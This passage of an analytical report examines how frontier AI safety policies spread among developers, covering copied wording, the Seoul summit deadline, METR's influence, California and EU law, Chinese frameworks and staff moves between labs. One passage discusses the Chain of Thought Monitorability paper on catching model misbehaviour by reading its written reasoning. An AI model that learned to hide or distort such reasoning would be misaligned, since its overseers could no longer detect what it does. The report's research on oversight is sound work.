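Six policies contain all nine elements, but their scores range from 18% to 34%. Developers seem to have copied the outline of a policy more readily than its substance. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy, so G42's third place warrants some caution.

They also calculated that a developer adopting the best treatment of every criterion found in any of the twelve policies would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where this combination would score 75% and the median is 20%. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while three other companies scored 25% and the remaining eight had nothing comparable. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

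The 54% is probably a little high, because taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion favours scores where the graders were generous, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to match. Anthropic's provision on a risk executive was public, and other companies could have written a similar one without any new science, but most didn't.

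The scores are also a limited measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the policies promised, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. They also took their standard from older industries and describe it as aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean it does a third of what it could.

### Signs of copying in the text

Developers could easily decide independently to test models before release, but some of the wording in their policies is specific enough to suggest borrowing.

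OpenAI's 2023 policy graded risks on four levels from low to critical, and Microsoft's February 2025 policy uses the same four. In the excerpts METR collected, both companies treat a model as critical if it could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so it would not be surprising if Microsoft had borrowed from OpenAI's policy. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon, which published its policy nine months later, calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds".

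OpenAI, an early adopter, may also have borrowed from Meta, a late one. Stelling and colleagues note that both companies give criteria for deciding which risks to cover, such as whether a risk is "net new" and whether its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta published its policy in February 2025, and in April OpenAI published the version that Stelling and colleagues scored. But both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose own report on these policies uses very similar criteria, so the two may have developed the criteria together.

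The developers' thresholds are still not comparable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found them fragmented. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "high" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm the model is expected to cause. Anthropic left its cyber threshold undecided in one version of its policy and dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

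Their model of expected harm shows why the difference matters. In simplified form, it is:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{exposure} \times \text{attacks per year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

Exposure depends on who can use the model, and equals 1 if anyone can use it over the internet. Suppose a model open to the public would lead to 1,000 extra attacks a year, of which 5% succeed and do $2 million of damage each, for an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer offers the model only to vetted customers, reducing exposure to 0.1, the expected harm is $10 million. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so it could be over OpenAI's threshold in both but over Google DeepMind's only when it is open to the public.

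Anterola and colleagues used their own estimates for most of these quantities in the cyber model. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to set a common threshold, but were more hopeful about AI that automates AI research, for which they proposed a threshold based on how fast AI progresses. They worry that when thresholds can't be compared, a company can adopt a weaker one and still claim to meet the same commitments as its rivals, which puts pressure on those rivals to weaken theirs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

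Looking only at the voluntary policies exaggerates the gaps somewhat. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes a second document, written for regulators, that does cover cyberattacks.

### Did the summit deadline cause the rush?

Ten companies published safety policies in the 17 months after Anthropic did, six of them in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit deadline. If each company had picked one of the 17 months at random, the chance of six or more choosing February 2025 would be about seven in a million. The companies didn't decide independently, so the exact figure means little. Copying can also bunch dates together, because each new policy makes the remaining companies look worse. But copying alone doesn't explain why the dates bunched in the month of the deadline.

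Meta, G42 and Cohere have different customers and are based in different countries, yet they published their frameworks within weeks of each other. All three had promised two governments that they would publish by a set date, which also suggests that the deadline prompted them. DeepSeek and Alibaba made no such promise, and neither had published a framework when Stelling and colleagues checked.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because companies chose whether to sign, and those willing to publish a policy were presumably also more willing to promise one. Signing was also not enough by itself, since six signatories had no policy by the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, judged that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met the commitment. These included Meta and xAI, although both had published something by then.

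Still, the deadline is the best explanation for when the later policies appeared. It can't explain the first three, which came before the commitments, or Magic's, since Magic was not an original signatory.

It is also unclear where the idea came from. At the Seoul summit, governments asked companies for thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop if the safeguards failed, roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. If governments would not have thought to ask for this without those examples, then Anthropic influenced Meta through the summit. If they would have asked for much the same anyway, the commitments were a common shock, and Anthropic's policy made little difference to Meta's. The dates fit both explanations, but records of how officials drafted the commitments might show which is right.

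### METR's part

METR was involved in frontier safety policies from the start. The Frontier Model Forum's account of how the first frameworks emerged in late 2023 names it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also offers to help developers that are considering a policy and has written example drafts for them. Developers that seem to copy Anthropic may therefore partly be copying METR. Similarly, many of the states that passed fair-trade laws after California did in 1931 used a text that a druggists' association had written.

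METR's advice can explain why so many policies have the same outline, but not why six companies published in one month. METR had published its ideas more than a year earlier, and they did not change that February. Its influence is also hard to separate from that of Anthropic's policy, because the two contain similar ideas. METR was not the only adviser either, since SaferAI advised G42.

The evidence that the policies resemble each other also calls for care, because much of it comes from METR, which promoted the idea. METR chose the nine elements by looking at the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then checked whether nine later policies had them too. This is a reasonable way to see what later companies kept, but it would miss anything they invented.

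### What the law requires

No law in force required any of the first twelve companies to publish when they did. The EU's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies may have acted in anticipation of regulation, since the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024 and California's legislature had passed the stricter SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Anticipation doesn't explain the rush in February 2025 well, because no legal deadline fell that month.

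The two laws have different requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to review it at least once a year. Breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

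Europe's code is more specific about content, calling for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. California asks developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds but lets them decide where to set them. In an analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly called this a very light-touch approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends it on the grounds that companies have much of the expertise and the state can check their claims. Such a law guarantees that companies have policies but won't make their thresholds comparable.

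Anthropic's compliance framework, which covers cyberattacks, is the clearest case of a developer writing a document because of a law. The company announced it on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary framework. Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning practices they had adopted by choice. If so, the law's main effect on the early adopters may be to keep those practices in place.

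Law could also account for some of the improvement after the first rush. In METR's edition of March 2025, the twelve policies contained 84 of a possible 108 elements. By December, the same twelve companies' policies contained 89. Nvidia and xAI, for instance, had added accountability provisions. The EU published its code and California passed SB 53 between the two counts, but developers also had time to read each other's policies, so the increase doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

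Some revisions are prompted by a developer's own models rather than by rivals or the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August 2026 after a new model, Astra, came close to the policy's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic has its own explanation for why other developers followed. It hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that it can compete while taking safety seriously, and customers, staff and the public then expect the same of its rivals. Its safety policy is the usual example, and Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that other labs had voluntarily adopted similar approaches.

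The first two followers fit this account fairly well. OpenAI published three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind five months after that. They were Anthropic's closest competitors, and both published before any summit required it. But all three companies also had founders or senior staff who had worried about catastrophic risks from AI for years. These companies were the most likely to write such a policy anyway, so we can't tell from the dates whether Anthropic's example influenced the other two.

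Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objects that the race is slow. Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, and AI models improved greatly in between. Adler accepts that competition can make companies safer in some ways, since customers complain when a model is unreliable and a rival's fix makes the problem harder to ignore. But this pressure doesn't guarantee that every company will be safe enough, and one careless developer could do a lot of damage. Adler therefore also wants rules that set a minimum.

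Pressure from rivals can be real even if it works slowly. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of adopting a policy in any month without pressure and a 5% chance with it. The chance that it adopts in exactly the seventeenth month is then 1.4% without pressure and 2.2% with it. Meta's delay is therefore no evidence against weak pressure, but it is evidence against strong pressure. If rivals had raised the monthly chance to 30%, a developer would adopt in exactly the seventeenth month only about once in a thousand cases.

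The reply supports the claim that Anthropic's example had some effect, but it doesn't address Adler's main point. A company that takes 17 months to adopt a framework may release several models in the meantime, and Mistral still had no framework at the end of 2025. Anthropic doesn't seem to disagree with him much, since it supported SB 53 and has asked for a similar federal law. In Meta's case, the deadline explains the timing better than rivalry does, because Meta went 16 months without following Anthropic's example and then published its framework in the month it had promised to.

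Rivals can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that under several policies, developers measure risk relative to what competitors have released, which could let them all relax their standards together.

### Promises and conduct

A published policy may change little inside the company. When the Future of Life Institute checked eight developers in November 2025, Anthropic and xAI reported that they had put most of their policies into practice. OpenAI and Z.ai were still doing so, and the Institute couldn't tell how much Google DeepMind or Meta had done.

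The case of xAI is a reason to doubt such reports. xAI's draft policy of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them on cyber tests. xAI released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that the final policy, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, because the final text mentions thresholds that the company "may utilize".

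Broader evidence comes from an earlier set of promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing their models with outside experts and protecting model weights, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers scored each case separately, agreed on about three quarters of them and settled the rest by discussion.

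The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The study gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

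The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had over 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Several of the later signatories, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not mainly developers of AI models, so some of the commitments hardly applied to them.

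Grouping the companies by Frontier Model Forum membership gives almost the same split as grouping them by signing date. The Forum's six members all signed in July and averaged 74.4%. The only other company to sign that month, Inflection AI, scored 36.7%, below the September average. That is slight evidence against the idea that signing early made a company more diligent, but Inflection is a poor test because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in early 2024.

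These scores are suggestive but limited evidence of decoupling. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose it would score zero, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. The average may also be too high, because companies earned full marks on the commitment to label AI-generated images and audio even if their models produced neither. That commitment had the highest average of the eight, at 92.2%.

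The study can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. Some companies may have earned points for things they were already doing. The White House commitments had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them, but the Seoul commitments at least required each company to publish a document by a fixed date, so outsiders could see who missed the deadline.

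## Does location matter among AI developers, and have practices crossed borders?

Six of the first twelve companies to publish a frontier safety policy are based in the San Francisco Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. If being near other developers leads a company to adopt such a policy sooner, these six should tend to have published theirs earlier than the other six. Ranking the twelve by publication date is a simple way to check this, but it can show only an association.

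### The location test

METR's list of the twelve seems to be in chronological order, except that Naver probably published before Magic. Naver announced its framework on 17 June 2024. Magic's exact date is uncertain, but Clark (2024) reported its policy as news in *Import AI 378* on 6 July. The English version on Naver's (2024) technology site is dated 7 August, which would explain why METR placed Naver after Magic.

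The rest of the order is reasonably well supported. The copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* dates Meta's policy to 3 February 2025 and Microsoft's to 8 February. The file name of xAI's draft contains the date 20 February, and an earlier version of METR's list included that draft before Nvidia had published anything. The exact dates for G42, Cohere and Amazon are less clear, but the order of these three doesn't affect the test because none of them is in the Bay Area.

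In METR's order, the Bay Area companies hold ranks 1, 2, 4, 6, 11 and 12, which add up to 36. If location made no difference, the expected total would be 39 (six times the average rank of 6.5), so the Bay Area companies were slightly early. But 323 of the 924 ways to pick six ranks out of twelve add up to 36 or less. Chance alone would therefore produce a total this low about 35% of the time, so the test detects no advantage for the Bay Area.

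Google DeepMind is hard to classify by location because its headquarters are in London but it also has staff in California, where its parent company Google is based. Counting it as Californian gives the Bay Area seven companies and raises the expected total to 45.5.

| Order used | Google DeepMind counted in | Bay Area total | Expected total | Chance of a total this low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's | London | 36 | 39 | 35% |
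| METR's | California | 39 | 45.5 | 17% |
| Naver before Magic | London | 37 | 39 | 41% |
| Naver before Magic | California | 40 | 45.5 | 22% |

Twelve cases contain so little information that moving one company across the Atlantic in the analysis halves the probability. None of the four results is close to the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

All four also count Anthropic as a Bay Area company, though it had nobody to follow. A better test of whether being near Anthropic made other companies quicker is to leave Anthropic out and rank the other eleven. If Google DeepMind is counted as a London company, the five remaining Bay Area companies rank 1, 3, 5, 10 and 11. These ranks add up to 30, exactly the total expected if location made no difference.

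The test could still miss a real Bay Area advantage. With six companies in each group, the Bay Area ranks would have to add up to 28 or less to pass the 5% threshold, as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 11 do. If a Bay Area company without a policy were twice as likely at any moment to publish one as a company elsewhere, the test would detect the difference only about 23% of the time.

If neighbouring companies copy each other, they might also publish close together, even if neither is early. Microsoft and Amazon, both based in or near Seattle, are next to each other on METR's list. But both published in the month of the deadline that companies had accepted at the Seoul summit, as did G42 in Abu Dhabi and Cohere in Toronto.

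### Companies that published nothing, and policies that promise little

The test leaves out companies that never published a policy. Among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, METR recognised policies from six of the seven in the Bay Area (all but Inflection AI) and six of the thirteen elsewhere. This is better evidence for location than the ranks are, but chance would produce a gap at least this large in the Bay Area's favour about 11% of the time. Of the seven companies outside the Bay Area without a recognised policy, three are Chinese, so the gap may have more to do with countries than with cities. In Abu Dhabi, G42 published a policy but the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

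Being near Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the highest-scoring developers, doesn't seem to have made the other Bay Area companies' policies more thorough than those written in Seattle, Toronto or Abu Dhabi. In the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve policies, the six Bay Area companies averaged about 22% and the other six about 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole difference, since the other four Bay Area companies also averaged 16%.

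No published study isolates the effect of location on AI developers' safety practices. These calculations don't either, because twelve companies are too few to separate the effect of location from the effects of the staff and customers that Bay Area developers share.

### How a safety policy reached South Korea

Naver's case suggests that a safety practice can spread quickly over a long distance. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*, the company's framework was the first of its kind in South Korea. It addresses the risks of misuse and of what Naver calls "severe disempowerment of the human species", meaning that people lose influence over AI systems.

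Some details of Naver's framework had close precedents abroad. Naver said it would assess its most capable systems every three months, and again if their capabilities grew more than sixfold. Google DeepMind's first framework, published a month earlier, used the same intervals, although it measured the sixfold increase in computing power. Anthropic's first policy had used three months and a fourfold increase. Two companies could easily choose three months independently, but the sixfold figure is specific enough to suggest that Naver's staff had read Google DeepMind's document.

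In the Korean text of its framework (2024), Naver says it was developing the framework in line with global trends. Naver also changed what it borrowed. It added a matrix that sets safeguards according to a system's purpose. For example, only qualified users could access a tool for developing biochemical materials. It also planned to work with foreign governments and companies to identify risks particular to their cultures.

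Naver published its AI safety framework despite being far from California, but geography may still have mattered. The South Korean government had co-hosted the Seoul summit less than four weeks earlier. Naver might have felt more pressure from a summit in its own country's capital than from developers across the Pacific, though we can't tell from only one such company.

### What Chinese developers have promised

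China is a harder test of whether safety practices cross borders, because its leading developers work far from California under a different regulator, and their government treats the United States as a rival. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes what Chinese companies and officials have published and recommends that China require frontier safety policies. That recommendation gives Zhang and colleagues some reason to stress how well the idea fits Chinese practice, but they also report where it hasn't caught on.

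In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess safety before releasing a model, keep testing it throughout its life and set up a way of dealing with vulnerabilities. Their tests were to include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

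The organisers updated the commitments at a conference in July 2025, and five more companies signed. Under the new text, companies should strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the phrase is vague. None of the pledges they quote includes either of the Seoul commitments' central features, which are thresholds for dangerous abilities and a requirement that a company stop if its safeguards fail.

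In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a more detailed document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, for developers to adopt. It sets two kinds of threshold. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. The thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. For example, a model crosses a red line if it makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents.

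Under the framework, developers should also predict these abilities before training by using scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources used in training. They should then test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. The Laboratory went beyond proposing the framework and published a technical report on applying it. But a research institute's framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Laboratory's role in China so far looks more like that of METR in the United States, which also wrote example policies for companies to adapt.

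The leading Chinese companies have published much less. METR's December 2025 list included no Chinese companies, so DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) were all absent. Zhang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had still not published the frameworks they promised, though Zhipu's case is disputed. Any company could have published a policy since June.

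Chinese companies may do more safety testing than they publish. Zhang and colleagues cite a press report that DeepSeek had tested whether its models could replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but had not released the results. If the report is right, DeepSeek adopted part of the practice without the policy, the reverse of decoupling. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations, so it is hard to know how common private testing is.

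### Which parts came from abroad?

Some of what Chinese developers promise resembles American and British documents, but much of it has a closer source in Chinese rules.

| Element in Chinese documents | Closest earlier source |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment before public release | Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023 |
| Testing throughout a model's life, with red-teaming | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
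| Thresholds for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | American and British developers' policies, from September 2023 |
| Biological tests named in the Shanghai framework | Test sets built mainly by American researchers |
| Plans for preventing, detecting and recovering from AI emergencies | China's system for natural disasters and accidents |
| Checks that output upholds "core socialist values" | Chinese content rules |

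The Chinese companies' December 2024 commitment to assess models before release, shown in the first row, was largely a promise to obey the law. China's *Interim Measures* for generative AI took effect in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published its policy. They already required providers whose models could influence public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment. The commitment's similarity to Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices therefore may not mean that the Chinese companies were following them.

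Chinese assessments also cover different risks. The national standard of April 2025 lists 31, grouped under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. In an early draft from February 2024, TC260, the committee that sets these standards, had told providers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 also covers weapons and loss of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but the framework isn't binding.

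Evidence of borrowing is stronger for the Shanghai framework. Its biological tests include WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, and LAB-Bench, which measures practical skills in biology research. METR reports that Anthropic also used LAB-Bench to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by the publication AI Frontiers that found the Laboratory's evaluations converging with American and British ones. Gilardi, following Kurt Weyland, distinguishes principles from specific models. Testing before release is a principle, which China reached through its own law, while named tests tied to capability thresholds are a specific model.

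The emergency plans have a domestic source in Chinese law, which divides the handling of any emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies fit into the first two phases. If they are right, Chinese officials could adopt this American idea as an extension of their own disaster planning, and an outsider comparing the documents might not recognise it as borrowed.

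### How ideas crossed the border

Summits are the best-documented channel for safety practices to cross borders. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, so all three Chinese companies accepted a text that called for risk thresholds. Seven months after the summit, the Chinese industry alliance produced its own commitments. METR's page lists a Carnegie Endowment article on how these mirror the Seoul commitments. The timing and wording are consistent with influence from Seoul but don't prove it, and the alliance could also have drawn on the 2023 rules.

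Published research crosses borders more easily than either. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could produce complete attack code, which is close to the question American developers ask about novices. The report refers to risk frameworks from the European Union, Britain and major AI developers.

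Chinese and foreign scientists have also written documents together. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan joined foreign experts in a statement that called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, so he could take the idea directly to officials. TC260 released its first draft on AI emergencies three months later. The timing is again consistent with foreign influence, but China had been building its emergency system since the early 2000s and could have extended it to AI without foreign scientists suggesting it.

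*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a two-day workshop at which twenty people from several jurisdictions discussed AI that carries out AI research. They broadly agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations. Researchers from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to a set of safety research priorities connected with a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, as did researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Employees who work on such texts learn what their rivals consider important, though their companies don't have to act on it.

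Translation makes some of this exchange across borders possible, in both directions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated China's safety requirements for generative AI into English. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities in China, Britain and the United States, used AI models to help translate their Chinese sources. Language is probably a smaller barrier to reading a rival's policy than it was a decade ago.

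### Does the pressure travel with the ideas?

Even if practices can spread through all these channels, distance, language and rivalry between states may limit the pressure to match. Evidence from China partly supports this. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, studied more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents in their original languages. They found that American developers defined and tested for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese developers acknowledged the practice but hadn't systematically adopted it. Since the Chinese developers knew of the practice, lack of information can't explain the difference.

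Weak pressure could explain why some Chinese developers have no published policy with thresholds on biological weapons. Every provider of a public chatbot in China must satisfy the same regulator, which doesn't ask for such thresholds. METR's list includes no such policy from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so neither would lose a Chinese bank's business to the other by lacking one. Rivalry between states may also discourage these policies, because a company could find it risky to publish evidence that its model is good at cyberattacks.

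Distance, language and strategic rivalry are separate barriers, though. Naver followed Anthropic within nine months despite the distance and a different language. G42 is also far from California. Neither company's government is a strategic rival of the United States, which suggests that rivalry is the most important barrier. But China also differs from South Korea in its regulator and its domestic market, and comparing a few companies can't show which of these differences kept Zhipu from doing what Naver did.

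A company can also fall behind without facing any of these barriers. Mistral is based in Paris and competes with American developers for European customers, yet it had no framework on METR's list and came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index's summary calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". xAI scored below both Alibaba and Zhipu, although its American rivals had been publishing policies and test results for years in the same language and often in the same region.

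Chinese regulators could spread frontier safety policies to Chinese developers faster than competition has. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring companies to adopt such a policy and pass tests for dangerous capabilities before registering a model. If officials accepted this, DeepSeek and Alibaba would have to adopt a practice that began in San Francisco, whether or not they felt pressure from the companies there.

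## Do staff moves and shared institutions carry practices between AI developers?

Staff moves may be the main way two developers in the same city influence each other, while two on different continents may influence each other through shared outside testers. Studies of personnel proximity in the semiconductor and computer industries have found correlations but have not estimated causal effects. For AI developers, the only evidence is sequences of events, some of which are well documented.

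### What a new employee brings

A developer might state in its safety policy that it tests whether its models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone who has run that test knows things the policy leaves out, such as how many weeks to allow before a release, which prompts draw out abilities that a quick test misses, and which alarming results turned out to be scoring errors. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people can do but can't fully put into words. A rival developer can copy the written policy, but it may have to hire someone who has run the test to learn the rest.

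Researchers can use patent citations to check whether knowledge moves with people. Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, traced citations to important semiconductor patents. Some citations would be local anyway because chip companies cluster together, so Almeida and Kogut compared the locations of the citing patents with those of similar patents from the same period that didn't cite the original. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. They also tracked patent holders who changed employers and found that these moves influenced how much knowledge passed between companies in a region.

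Patents are public, so an engineer across the country could have read them just as easily as one nearby. The citations still clustered locally, which suggests that access to a document isn't always enough to spread the ideas in it. This is some reason to think that sharing a city matters even for what AI developers publish. But regions where companies do similar work may have both more job changes and more local citations, even if neither causes the other.

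Silicon Valley's reputation for job-hopping seems deserved. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in its computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Their 2005 working paper put the difference at about 0.8 percentage points a month, or 40% above average. If 2% of staff change employers each month, about 22% will do so at least once within a year, compared with about 29% at a monthly rate of 2.8%.

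One possible reason is that California has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set time. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which fits this explanation. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

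Local law affects how quickly staff can move between AI developers, regardless of how far apart the developers are. A safety researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic a few days later. In London, Google DeepMind has held some staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year, Business Insider reported in April 2025. After a year away, a researcher's knowledge of the latest models and tests would be largely out of date.

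### Who has moved, and what went with them?

A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. The table lists some later moves by people who work on safety or security.

| Person | Moved from | Moved to | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic, then independent research | Google DeepMind | 2023 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, and Google DeepMind before that | Anthropic | 2024 |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines in 2025 | 2024 |
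| Lilian Weng | OpenAI | Thinking Machines, a start-up | By 2025 |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI | 2026 |

Leike's move is the clearest case of work following a person. At OpenAI he co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He resigned in May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team, and announced that he would continue its mission at Anthropic. His new team would study, among other things, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. He and his OpenAI colleagues had published a paper on that problem five months earlier. But Anthropic had been working on related problems for years and anyone could read the paper, so Anthropic might have taken up this work without him.

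Nanda worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour, and later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In this case too, much of the method was public, so his move may have sped up work that Google DeepMind would have done anyway.

Both cases concern research. Rules about testing or release that demonstrably moved with an employee are harder to find. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but the best-known policy to pass between the two companies, the frontier safety policy, went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Anthropic published its version first.

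That doesn't rule out influence through staff, because people keep in touch with former colleagues. In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (2010), a study of semiconductor companies, Corredoira and Rosenkopf found that a company that lost employees became more likely to cite patents from the companies that hired them. The effect was stronger when the two companies were geographically far apart, perhaps because nearby companies had other ways of learning about each other's work. OpenAI's staff could similarly have learned about Anthropic's policy from former colleagues who had moved there.

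People also bring ideas to developers from outside organisations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that developers should protect their ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Its lead authors were Tomek Korbak, then at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Their co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI and continued to press for protecting this ability. But OpenAI had published its own research on monitoring such reasoning before their paper appeared, so they may have joined because it already shared their view.

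Developers can also lose know-how when the people who run a practice leave or change roles. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, lost two heads in less than a year. OpenAI reassigned the first in July 2024, and his successor had left the role by the following April. The company said it had moved all safety governance to a committee whose leaders rotate yearly, partly to avoid losing knowledge and expertise. The written rules survived, since OpenAI published a new version of its policy on the day the second departure became news, but it is harder to know whether the new staff could run the tests as well.

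### Do moves spread concern about safety or concentrate it?

Staff moves can widen the gap between developers, because staff who worry about safety may leave for a developer that already agrees with them. Suppose developers A and B each employ 100 people, and 60 at A and 40 at B would delay a release over an unresolved safety problem. If ten of those 40 leave B for A, and B replaces them with people who wouldn't delay, the proportion rises to 64% at A (70 out of 110) and falls to 30% at B. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 34, although ten people have carried their knowledge from one company to the other.

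Some departures fit this account. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Carlini said he moved partly because people at Anthropic cared about the same safety problems as he did and would let him work on them. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one.

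The ratios cover engineers in general, who may have moved for money, interesting work or the chance to join a fast-growing company. When Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but denied that OpenAI had failed to support that work. He left Anthropic after about six months. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI to lead its preparedness work, which is the kind of move most likely to carry Anthropic's methods to a rival.

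The evidence leans towards sorting, at least between OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, staff moves mostly take safety know-how to a developer that already has plenty of it. The risk of losing staff could still spread safety practices indirectly. A company that drops a safeguard its researchers value may have to replace those who leave, and California law makes their threat to leave more credible.

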